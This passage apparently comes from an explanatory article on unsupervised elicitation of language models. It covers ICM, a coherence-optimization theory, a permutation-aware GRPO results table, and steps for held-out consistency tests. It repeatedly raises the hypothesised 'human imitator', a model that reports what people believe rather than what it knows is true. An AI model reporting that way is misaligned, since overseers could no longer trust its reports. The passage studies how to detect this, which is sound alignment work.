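The method has a clear limit for the same reason. The researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and used ICM to judge which of two poems was better. It did no better than guessing, because nothing in pretraining connects a good poem with the word "sun".

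Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as its joint log-probability under the model:

log p(a₁) + log p(a₂ given a₁) + log p(a₃ given a₁ and a₂) + …

Preferring coherent answers then works like preferring simple explanations, with the pretrained model as the measure of simplicity. The paper proves that, among methods of this type, the best guaranteed accuracy comes from the measure closest to the process that generates the correct answers, and argues that a pretrained model is the closest available. The theorem applies to a mixture of labelled and unlabelled questions, and it guarantees little where the pretraining text is systematically wrong.

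This only partly solves the problem of the human imitator. At guessing an author's gender, ICM did much better than the five annotators, who were consistent but often wrong, so it wasn't just reproducing what they would say. But on the other tasks, a model that imitated a well-informed person would score as well as an honest one. None of these tests covers the vault case, where every available person believes the same false thing.

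*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tests such methods on data where a feature other than truth is prominent, such as political leaning or what people believe. It also tests them on unbalanced sets of examples and on tasks beyond the model's ability, where a method may still return confident answers. One hope is to combine several label-free predictors, in case one of them tracks the truth. The other is to add labels for easy questions and rely on the model to generalise to hard ones.

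### Keeping some changes out of training

After a developer trains a model to agree across option orders, a low flip rate mainly shows that the training worked. It is weaker evidence about the model's knowledge than it was before training, much as zero flips are weak evidence when the design guarantees them. It is also weaker evidence about how the model would do on other consistency checks, since correcting forecasts to satisfy some conditions didn't reliably make them more consistent on others.

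Permutation-aware GRPO shows how much the choice of test matters. The options' letters and places always changed together during training, but Zheng, Yuan and colleagues then tested the trained Llama model by changing the letters alone and the places alone. The table gives accuracy, then consistency. In both PreferenceBench and JudgeBench, the model picks the better of two replies.

| Benchmark | Both together, as in training | Letters only | Places only |
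|---|---|---|---|
| PreferenceBench | 86.2%, 87.2% | 74.9%, 62.8% | 74.2%, 66.9% |
| JudgeBench | 57.1%, 58.3% | 56.3%, 79.0% | 55.0%, 45.5% |
| GPQA | 32.1%, 57.2% | 22.0%, 67.2% | 27.9%, 65.0% |

On PreferenceBench, consistency was more than 20 points lower for both new changes than for the trained change. On GPQA, changing only the letters gave higher consistency than the trained change, but accuracy was below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers don't give figures for the untrained model under the new changes, so we can't tell from the table how far the training carried over.

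A developer who wants an independent test could proceed like this:

1. Sort the possible changes into families, such as reordering, renaming and rewording. A model trained on 23 orders of four options will probably handle the 24th, so that order isn't a real test.
2. Train on some families and keep at least one entirely for testing.
3. Keep some questions out of training as well. If the model is consistent only on the training questions, it may have memorised their answers. If it is consistent on new questions but only under the trained changes, it has learned to ignore those changes and little else.
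4. Include edits that should alter the answer, which expose a model that has become constant or too invariant.
5. Run the held-out test once, at the end. If the developer uses it to choose between versions of the model or to decide when to stop training, it becomes part of the training signal.
6. Label a small random sample of the new questions and follow accuracy on a separate labelled sample during training. Agreement alone can't show when to stop.

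Held-out changes still can't distinguish the honest reporter from the human imitator, because both would pass a new check as easily as an old one. Telling them apart requires questions whose answers the developer knows but the people being imitated would get wrong, such as questions about a staged theft from the vault.
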